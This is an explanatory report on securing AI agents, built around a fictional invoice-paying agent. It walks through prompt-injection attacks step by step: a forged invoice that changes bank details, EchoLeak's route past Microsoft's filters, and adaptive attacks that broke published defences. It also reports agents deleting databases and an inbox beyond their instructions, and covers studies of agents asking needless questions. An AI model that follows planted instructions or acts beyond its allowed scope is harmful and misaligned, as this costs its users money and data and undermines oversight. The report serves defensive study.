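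Two other incidents followed a similar pattern, although the accounts are much less detailed. Qu and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 in which an agent from Replit, which offers tools for building software, destroyed more than 1,200 records. Callum Evans of the IT consultancy SHI mentions an agent that nearly deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, after it "lost" her original instruction. That agent ran on OpenClaw, one of the four programs that Huang and colleagues tested.

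| Incident | Instructed | Permitted by the systems | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Carry out a deployment task | Deleting database records | Destroyed more than 1,200 records |
| PocketOS | Work on a routine task in staging, under rules against some destructive commands | Deleting storage volumes at the cloud provider | Deleted the live database and its backups |
| OpenClaw | Follow an instruction that the agent later lost | Deleting mail | Nearly deleted the whole inbox |

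In each case, the systems allowed the agent to do more than the person wanted, leaving only the instructions to restrict it further. At PocketOS, the agent's wrong guess would have done no harm if the token had been valid only for its intended purpose. Crane similarly wrote that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Better instructions might still have helped, since the agent could have asked about the credentials before looking for another way in.

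### The objection that a questioning agent is useless

An agent that asks Anna about every invoice saves her little work. She would also get used to answering without thinking, as can happen with frequent approval requests. Some agents do ask too many questions. Pu and colleagues, using a language model as a judge, found unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked any questions.

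Telling an agent to ask when it is unsure doesn't reliably solve the problem of incomplete instructions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models given only such a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained models with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which favours useful questions. The other depends on whether the query was ambiguous, which discourages needless questions.

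The objection is weaker against an agent that chooses its questions well. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both solved 32 percentage points more of the tool-use tasks with the question tool than without it, but Sonnet asked about half as many questions (about 0.8 per trial, compared with about 1.7 for GPT-5.2). In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands had the least overreach and the highest completion rate, although its figures leave out runs that exceeded the time limit.

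How often an agent asks questions also depends on what it is told about the user's availability. In tests by Pu and colleagues, Sonnet asked 266 questions across 300 trials when told that the user was waiting to answer them, but only 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. The question tool raised the average score for partial progress by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. A company can therefore adjust how often an agent asks, but it loses some accuracy when it discourages questions.

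In the fictional company, the agent could note what is unclear while reading the week's invoices and send Anna one message before it pays anything. The message would contain two questions, one about the two March invoices and one about the 20,000-euro payment, followed by a list of the labels it had assumed for her to skim.

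## What does an agent do when someone manipulates its instructions?

Asking Anna helps the fictional invoice agent when her instructions are unclear, but not when an email from a criminal seems to give it a clear answer. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and anyone who knows the address of the invoice mailbox can send such text to the agent.

### Why the model cannot tell who may command it

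The fictional agent's program sends the model everything in one long text, from Anna's request to the contents of the invoices. The program can label each part with its origin, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the labels are also text, and a model sometimes ignores them. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that language models lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

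Websites have long had a weakness that looks similar. Many early sites pasted visitors' text directly into commands written in SQL, a database language. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could make the database run it. Programmers solved this problem, known as SQL injection, with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

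Nobody has found a way to make language models separate instructions from data as databases do. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against expecting one in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A database handles commands and data by different processes, whereas a model processes all its input in the same way, by predicting the next piece of text. In his view, developers who train a model to prefer some instructions, or who mark outside text as data, are trying to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have it.

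The agent can't ignore every instruction in outside text, because some are part of its task. An invoice, for example, requests payment of a certain amount to a certain account by a certain date. Newer benchmarks such as AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test a safety filter, include third-party instructions that help the agent with its task. The agent therefore has to decide which outside instructions to follow, and an attacker can make harmful ones look like part of the task.

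### Four ways to reach the model

| Form | Where the attacker's text enters | In the fictional company | How long it can have an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user's own message | The trainee writes that the standing instructions no longer apply, then requests a payment | The rest of the conversation |
| Indirect injection | Emails, files or web pages that the agent reads | A forged invoice contains a request to change a supplier's bank account | As long as the text stays in the model's context |
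| Misleading tool description | The description that comes with a tool | A currency converter's description includes an instruction to send it a copy of every invoice | Every run with that tool connected |
| Poisoned memory | Notes that the agent keeps for later sessions | A false note records that supplier 212 has changed banks | Until somebody deletes the note |

Microsoft distinguishes direct injection, where the user is the attacker, from indirect injection, where a well-meaning user gives the system a document that somebody else has tampered with. The difference matters for permissions. The payment service would still reject a payment for the fictional trainee, but a stranger's invoice reaches the model while the agent is working for Anna, so the stranger benefits from her rights.

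Misleading tool descriptions are easy to overlook because staff rarely see them. The agent program adds them to the model's context before the agent opens any invoices. A supplier could also change a description after the company has reviewed the tool. Companies face these risks when they connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) offers guidance on injection.

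Some companies already try to poison the memory of AI assistants for marketing. Microsoft found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button sends the visitor's assistant a prepared prompt that tries to make it remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts, so it doesn't show how many assistants stored the instruction. A fraudster could use the same method to make an assistant remember false bank account details.

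### A forged invoice

Suppose the fictional company hasn't yet taken away the agent's permission to edit supplier records, and a criminal knows that the company buys from supplier 212.

1. On Monday, the criminal emails an invoice for 4,300 euros in the supplier's usual layout. It gives a new bank account and contains a short passage claiming that the supplier has changed banks and that its record needs updating before payment.
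2. On Tuesday, Anna asks the agent to pay whatever is due this week.
3. The agent program opens the invoice and adds its text to the model's context, after Anna's request.
4. The model treats the passage as part of the job and selects the tool for editing supplier records.
5. The program makes the edit, and the records system accepts it.
6. On the next pass, the model selects the payment tool, and the program schedules 4,300 euros to the new account.

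The company's systems could check the following points without finding anything wrong:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the genuine agent program making the request? | Yes, it has a valid certificate |
| Is the token unaltered and still in date? | Yes |
| May Anna edit supplier records and schedule payments? | Yes |
| May the agent do both for her? | Yes |
| Is the amount within the agent's limit of 10,000 euros? | Yes |
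| Does the payment go to the account on record? | Yes, because the agent has just changed the record |

No check establishes who wrote the invoice. The agent has become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and the criminal needed no password or token. The last check in the table gives false assurance here because it compares the criminal's account number with a copy of itself.

A rule that blocks payments to recently changed accounts would delay this payment for a few days. Unless somebody phoned the supplier in that time, the rule would then allow payments to the false account, and the agent would start sending the money for supplier 212's genuine invoices to the criminal.

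If the agent follows the update plan and copies bank details from invoices into the records, the criminal could even leave out the passage about changing banks. A filter that looks for planted instructions would then find nothing. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a related limit on some defences. In their example, hidden text in a hotel listing makes the model recommend that hotel, so the attacker succeeds even though the agent does nothing outside its task.

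### How AgentDojo measures attacks

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo to measure how often injection works. Researchers can plant text in it and see exactly what the agent does. It simulates an office with email and files, a Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools in total. The first version had 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

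Each test combines an ordinary task with an attacker goal from the same setting. The bank setting, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which make 144 combinations. The four settings together have 629. The framework is open to additions, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 combinations.

When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts, mailboxes and files to see what changed. Some other benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because text that fools the agent could also fool the judge.

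| Measure | Definition | What would count in the fictional company |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | Share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks | Paying the right invoice |
| Utility under attack | Share of tests in which the agent completes the ordinary task without harmful side effects | Paying the right invoice and leaving the supplier's record alone |
| Targeted attack success rate | Share of tests in which the attacker's goal is met | Sending money to the criminal's account |

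A low attack success rate means little without the other two measures. An agent that shut down whenever it saw an email would resist every attack, but it would also fail to pay any invoices. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably in part because weaker models failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

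Knowing the names of the user and the model helped an attacker little against GPT-4o. A message that used neither name succeeded in 45.8% of tests, compared with 47.7% for one that used both correctly. A wrong name cut the success rate by about half. Keeping the names secret would therefore have given a company little protection against an attacker who left them out instead of guessing.

### The January 2025 hijacking experiments

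A model can resist the few ready-made attacks that came with AgentDojo and still be vulnerable to others. In January 2025, the US body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed that this gap can be large. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo.

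CAISI's staff worked with attack specialists from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest older attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker could succeed without detailed knowledge of the victim's systems.

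CAISI then tested five attacker goals, trying each attack 25 times. The goals ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email, through running a malicious program, to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% over repeated attempts, because a model's output varies between runs and an attack that fails once may work later.

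That average combines goals that would cause very different amounts of harm. Attackers could easily get an agent to run a malicious program, which is highly damaging. They succeeded less often at stealing large amounts of data, but that would do far more harm than a stray email. From the average alone, a company can't tell whether an agent sometimes sends a silly message or sometimes gives away the company's files.

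The model is nearly two years old, so the 81% figure can't be applied to current agents. The comparison with 11% still holds because both figures are for the same model.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 12 published defences. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some of the defences guard against users who want forbidden content, and the rest against prompt injection. For most of them, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero.

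For the tests on AgentDojo, the researchers automated the attacks. A language model wrote a batch of candidate texts, and a program planted each one and ran the defended agent. A second model scored how close the agent had come to the attacker's goal. The program returned the most promising texts and their scores to the first model, which wrote improved versions. The program could try up to 800 texts in each test, and the researchers counted the defence as broken if any of them worked.

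The table shows some results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is one of AgentDojo's standard texts.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and outside text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
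| PromptGuard | A trained filter looks for injected text | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Another trained filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a neutral task and looks for the same tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON looked perfect against the fixed attack but not against the adaptive one. PIGuard did best against the adaptive attack, but it also blocked harmless text, so the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Training a model to resist injection worked no better than using filters. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack raised it to 96%.

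The underlying model made a larger difference than most of the defences. With GPT-5 Mini and no added defence, the fixed attack never worked, but the adaptive one succeeded in 75% of tests. With a defence added, the adaptive attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of tests, so at least one defence did not help.

Human attackers did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants between them succeeded in all 29.

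These attackers could watch how the defended agent responded to each attempt, and contestants also saw its reasoning and tool calls as it worked. A criminal attacking by email might lack these advantages. But the attackers rarely needed close to 800 attempts. Against Gemini, half of the successful searches found a working text within 13 to 46 tries, depending on the defence.

The study also leaves gaps that matter for an agent that pays invoices. Nasr and colleagues did not test AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic for present-day agents, or defences that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. Those defences would have blocked the attack by design in most of the study's scenarios, although they suit only some kinds of work.

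A larger public contest tested models rather than added defences. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year after the January 2025 experiments, reports on more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. Participants hijacked every model at least once, but they made an average of over 19,000 attempts per model. For buyers, the more useful finding is that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that the more capable ones weren't always safer.

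Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A company with a weaker model therefore can't assume its product is safe just because nobody has attacked it.

### Rates from 2026

Anthropic now reports injection rates in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The table gives figures for three of its 2026 models. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The benchmark figures for Opus 5 come from a passage of its system card in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the browser result comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. "Safeguards" are protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

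| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attacker could adapt | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | Not confirmed | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | Not confirmed | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | Not confirmed | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | Not confirmed | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | Off | Yes | 7.03% |
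| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | On | Yes | 2.09% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 0.2% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 0% |

The setting alone can change whether an agent resists injection. Opus 4.6 failed more than three-quarters of the time when it operated a graphical interface and the attacker had 200 attempts, yet someone who read only its coding result would conclude that injection was a solved problem.

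The rise in attack success on coding tasks from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for Opus 4.8 more likely reflects a stronger attack in the later test, which used an adaptive tool from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. The table therefore can't show whether the models became worse at resisting attacks. For Opus 4.8 in a browser, VentureBeat reports a rate of 31% before safeguards took effect. Professional attackers achieved this in web environments held out from the model's training. The rate is hard to compare with the others without knowing whether it counts single attempts or whole environments.

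Comparisons within a single benchmark are safer. On Gray Swan's benchmark, with attackers allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Schneier on Security quotes rates of 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, barely below its predecessor's 20.8%. Anthropic published this comparison, and its own model did best, but the gap between companies is wide enough that buyers have reason to ask for a model's attack success rate.

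The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on another, older Gray Swan test, in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. The single-attempt rate alone is therefore of little use to a company whose mailbox accepts unlimited email, since an attacker can keep trying.

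As with the trial invoices, the true rate could be higher than the zero observed for Opus 5 in the browser test, up to about 2.3% for attacks like those in the 129 scenarios.

### EchoLeak

Benchmarks use simulated mailboxes, but in early 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Labs found a comparable weakness in a real product. They named it EchoLeak, and it affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, documents and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), written by the head of the team, describes what they found.

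The attack began with an ordinary email to an employee from outside the company. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents. The text in the email led the model to pick out sensitive information and include it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

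Microsoft had protections at several points along this route, and the researchers found a way past each.

| Protection | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A filter for injected instructions | The email read like instructions for its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of links to outside websites | The filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link |
| A browser rule that allowed images only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft service would pass the request on to another address |

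Only the first of these failures was specific to language models. The other two were conventional software flaws that Microsoft was able to fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaws in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing them in May, and the researchers published their findings in June.

The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity and that there was no evidence criminals had used it. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. EchoLeak was therefore demonstrated on a real product but is not known to have been used to steal data. Ravia's claim that it was the first attack of its kind is harder to check, and Aim Labs had a protective product to sell.

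Copilot had permission to read the documents it used because the employee could read them. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to fetch data for it. He calls this a "scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. The fictional invoice agent would be vulnerable to the same kind of leak if it could send email.

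### Can training and filters solve the problem?

If better training and filters made successful prompt injection rare enough, it could become a manageable loss. Companies already tolerate some card fraud and clerks who occasionally pay a forged invoice. Recent results give this view some support. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic cut the attack success rate by more than half between two models, and safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%. The Decoder even suggested that Opus 5 may have solved injection in browsers.

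David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete solution. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy vulnerability, as they did with SQL injection, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the weakness lies in how the model handles all text. He advises companies to reduce both the chance and the impact of an attack, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop injection. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

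Some companies that stand to gain most from optimism share part of this view. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December that injection may never be fully solved. Microsoft advises customers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. Filters can still help. Microsoft (2025) explains that its own products combine hardened instructions, spotlighting and detection tools, and Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping filters as a limited part of a wider defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks with few resources.

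The optimists predict that manipulation will succeed at a low rate, and the NCSC's article denies that the rate will reach zero. Both could be right. They disagree about whether a company may rely on the model's resistance when it decides how much access to give an agent.

The numbers are evidence that some developers have made real progress on fixed benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence that the remaining risk is small, because the lowest rates come from tests in which attackers may not have been able to adapt to the model. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also had reported rates near zero. A figure such as 0.2% is best read as the rate for known attacks until people with time, money and knowledge of the defences have attacked the model and failed.

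No measurement can establish the NCSC's stronger claim either. A long run of successful attacks shows that present models are vulnerable, but developers might still design a model that receives commands and data separately. David C's argument is about how current models work, and he is suitably cautious in claiming only "a good chance".

Whether an attack success rate is acceptable depends on what a compromised agent can do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker against one of Anthropic's systems and describes it as a meaningful risk. That rate would be tolerable in an agent that sorts newsletters but alarming in one that moves money, particularly since a criminal can send more forged invoices at almost no cost.

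David C expects most attackers to need several attempts, so he recommends logging the model's input and output and investigating failed tool calls. If the fictional company received three invoices in a week with new bank accounts for supplier 212, it could treat them as a sign that somebody is testing the agent. It would also have to watch for successful attacks, because a criminal who gets the wording right on the first try produces no failed calls.

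The fictional company might reasonably accept Opus 5's benchmark rate of 0.2% for the accounting labels on invoices, which a clerk can correct, but it shouldn't accept that rate for changes to bank details. Even if the rate held for forged invoices, about one in 500 would, on average, result in a false bank account.

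## Which limits still hold when the agent has been misled?

If one forged invoice in 500 gets the fictional invoice agent to try to change a supplier's bank details, the company needs a limit that stops that attempt. An instruction to the model isn't enough, because the invoice has already misled the model. The component that permits or blocks the agent's actions must therefore be separate from the model that selects them.

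OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, is based on the same principle and recommends controls that keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. It also suggests assessing an agent by its maximum completed effect, the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. As long as the fictional agent can edit supplier records, that outcome is that it enters a false bank account for a supplier and every later payment to that supplier goes there.

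### Where to put the check

Complete mediation means checking every protected operation, with no way around the check. Zhou and Zhang trace the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. A policy enforcement point performs these checks and can sit in several places. Shajari notes that what it can prevent depends on whether it guards the point where the effect happens.

| Location in the fictional company | What it can check | What it can miss |
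|---|---|---|
| The agent program | The call, the task and the emails that the model has read | Anything that reaches the records system by another route |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Every call that passes through the gateway | Tools built into the agent program |
| The records system | Every edit to a supplier record | Where the new bank account number came from |

A check close to the agent has more information about the request, but a check close to the records is harder to bypass. A company can use more than one check. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a case study of combined defences, organises its experiments around the similar idea that what a check can enforce depends on the information available to it.

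Zhou and Zhang sort research on agents' access control into four families:

| Family | What it controls | In the fictional company |
|---|---|---|
| Policy specification and derivation | How a task and an organisation's rules become enforceable limits | Anna's request becomes a limit on suppliers and amounts |
| Identity and delegation | Who acts, for whom and with what authority | The token names Anna and the invoice agent |
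| Action and resource enforcement | Which calls, processes and connections may go ahead | A gateway refuses a payment of 12,000 euros |
| Information-flow control | What data may influence and where it may go | An account number from an email cannot enter a supplier record |

When the forged invoice misleads the agent, the agent's identity is still genuine and Anna's grant is still valid, so action enforcement or information-flow control has to stop the edit. Action enforcement can check the agent's calls or confine the programs that carry them out.

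### Checking each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system that checks every tool call against written rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the arguments, which are the values that the agent passes to the tool. For the fictional invoice agent, the rules might look like this in simplified form:

```
forbid  edit_supplier     when field == "bank account"
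allow   read_invoices
allow   read_supplier
allow   schedule_payment  when amount <= 10000
                          and account in ["...4471", "...8032"]
```

The list in the last rule contains the suppliers' accounts on record. When the agent makes a call, Progent goes through four steps:

1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the "forbid" rules and blocks the call if one matches.
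3. It tests the "allow" rules and lets the call through if one matches.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

These steps don't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask a person or return an explanation. Shi and colleagues use the explanation by default so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

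In the fictional case, the forged invoice leads the model to call "edit_supplier" for supplier 212 with a new bank account. The "forbid" rule matches the call, so the record doesn't change. If the model then tries to pay the new account directly, Progent blocks that too, because the account isn't on the list. No rule allows edits anyway, but the "forbid" rule matters if somebody later adds one so that the agent can correct addresses.

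Progent can also have a language model write rules for each task and propose changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. Only after opening the email does the agent discover that it has to read other messages and post a summary on Slack, so the original rules are too tight. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by calculation, compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. Writing A(P) for the set of calls that P allows, Progent applies the change automatically if:

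**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

Any change to the task rules that would allow a new call needs approval. Permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the rules. An organisation's fixed rules take priority, so task rules cannot allow anything the fixed rules forbid.

This guarantee covers new permissions but doesn't prevent existing ones from being misdirected. Suppose the fictional company's first set of rules allowed payments to any account. A forged invoice could lead the model to propose a rule that allows payments only to the criminal's account. The solver would correctly classify that as a reduction in permissions, and Progent would apply it without asking anyone.

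Argument rules also help little if the company wants the agent to update bank details, because a forged edit and a genuine one both name supplier 212, the same field and a valid account number. To tell them apart, somebody would have to keep a list of confirmed account numbers in the rule, or the system would have to track where each number came from.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a research design from 2025, does that tracking. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that it builds on the software developer Simon Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Anna's request to the fictional agent would go through these steps:

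1. The planning model receives Anna's request and descriptions of the tools, but no invoices. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When a line opens an invoice, the interpreter stores the text without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, extracts details such as the amount. It has no access to tools that could change anything.
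4. The interpreter records where each value came from. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's policies.

The program might look like this:

```
for invoice in read_invoices("due this week"):
    d = quarantined_model("supplier number and amount", invoice)
    s = read_supplier(d.supplier_number)
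    schedule_payment(s.account, d.amount)
```

The program has no step that edits a record. The forged passage about changing banks reaches only the quarantined model, which may return a wrong number but cannot call the editing tool. Outside text may determine which of the planned steps run but cannot add a step, a property Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity.

This separation isn't enough if the planning model chooses the update plan, which copies bank details from invoices into the records. The program then contains an editing step, and the interpreter would run it with the criminal's account number. Here the labels matter:

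| Value | Where it came from | What the company's policy could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of 4,300 euros | Email from outside | Use as a payment amount, up to 10,000 euros |
| Account in the supplier record | Company records | Use as the destination of a payment |
| Account on the forged invoice | Email from outside | No use in supplier records or payments |
| Account that Anna confirmed by phone | Anna | Use in supplier records |

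With this policy, the interpreter won't write the forged number into the record, but it will write a number that Anna has confirmed. Zhou and Zhang use "endorsement" for a decision that lets less trusted data influence a protected action. Fides tracks data differently, attaching labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness throughout the agent's loop.

The interpreter becomes critical software. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because features such as exceptions, which can abruptly change what a program does next, make it hard to prove how information flows. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

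### When several agents work together

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent and can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. They asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

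The database agent and the coordinating agent correctly kept the data from their planning models. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent marks as untrusted reaches the next as a trusted instruction.

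The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a separate set of values. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on data from a tool. If the fictional invoice agent handed payments to a scheduling agent, the instruction would be "schedule this payment", and the supplier and amount would be in the set of values.

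### Confining programs and credentials

Progent and CaMeL check what the agent asks a tool to do, but a tool can do something else as well. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool server that presents itself as a connection to Google Maps. Its code assembles a different network address from character codes and sends requests there. The agent's call looks harmless, so a rule about arguments would allow it. Servers on the agent's machine often run with the same privileges as the agent, including access to its files.

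AgentBound requires each tool server to have a manifest that lists the files, network connections and secrets it needs. A separate component runs the server and blocks access to anything else, much as a phone can let an app use the camera but not the contacts. The server's code doesn't need to change. In the fictional company, a currency converter with a manifest for one exchange-rate website couldn't read the invoice folder or send data to another address. If the attacker owned the approved website, the converter could still misuse anything the agent passed to it.

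Writing manifests by hand would be slow, so Bühler and colleagues generated them from source code. They collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and sent 96 generated manifests to the servers' developers. Of the manifests that developers replied about, 80.9% were correct without changes. This is encouraging, but a company would still have to review the manifests for the other servers. Enforcing the manifests added an average of 0.6 milliseconds.

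Like SUDP's custodian, a credential broker holds the keys and uses them on the agent's behalf, but it doesn't need Anna's signature for each payment. It checks that the agent may use the payment service, adds the credential to the request and returns only the result.

OpenAI recommends keeping credentials out of the model's context in this way. A broker would also avoid the problem at PocketOS, where the agent found a token in a file. But a broker that checks only the agent's identity will attach a valid credential to a harmful request.

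### The forged invoice at each layer

Confinement does not stop the fictional change of bank details, because the records tool is supposed to write to the records system, connects to the right address, and has a valid credential from the broker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* similarly notes that if a confined agent is allowed to send email, planted text can still make it send sensitive data in a plausible email.

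| Layer | If the agent's task includes no edits | If the agent may update bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Argument rules | Block the edit | Allow the edit, because its arguments look normal |
| CaMeL without data policies | The program has no editing step | Runs the edit with the criminal's number |
| CaMeL with a policy on bank accounts | The program has no editing step | Blocks the number because it came from an email |
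| Confinement and a simple broker | Allow the edit | Allow the edit |

The simplest protection is therefore a rule that forbids the agent to change bank details, preferably enforced by the records system itself so that the agent cannot bypass it. Data tracking is worth its complexity when the company wants the agent to make some changes but not others. Confinement protects against different attacks, such as those from a malicious currency converter.

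### Meta's Rule of Two

Some companies want a way to spot dangerous designs before they write detailed rules. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties of an agent:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The rule allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session unless a person approves its actions or there is another reliable check on them. The reasoning is that a typical theft needs all three. Planted text has to reach the model, the model has to have access to something valuable, and the result has to get out or take effect.

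The fictional invoice agent has all three properties, since it reads mail from strangers, opens supplier records and schedules payments. The company could remove one:

| Property removed | Meta's example for an email assistant | In the fictional company |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | A clerk checks each invoice before the agent sees it |
| Sensitive access | It runs in a test environment | The agent practises on invented suppliers |
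| Unsupervised effects | A person checks each draft, or it writes only to trusted recipients | The agent prepares payments and Anna confirms them |

The rule is easy to remember and would have flagged this agent before any testing. It also has large gaps, several of which Meta acknowledges. It does not address agents' own mistakes or excessive permissions, and it fails if people confirm warnings without reading them. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

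The published accounts of the PocketOS incident mention no attacker or outside text, so the agent appears to have had only properties B and C. It could therefore have complied with the rule and still deleted the database by mistake.

Trusted senders are another weak point, because a criminal who takes over a supplier's mailbox can send a forged invoice from the right address. The laundering experiment suggests that splitting the work into two sessions doesn't help if the first passes the invoice's text to the second. The second session needs plain values instead, such as a number for the amount, with a check that each has the expected form.

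### Security results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they report that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* lists the corresponding task completion rates. The developers of two newer systems, *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026), ran both Progent and CaMeL on the same benchmark for comparison.

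| Source of the test | System | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | No defence | 39.9% | 79.4% |
| Shi and colleagues | Progent | 1.0% | 76.3% |
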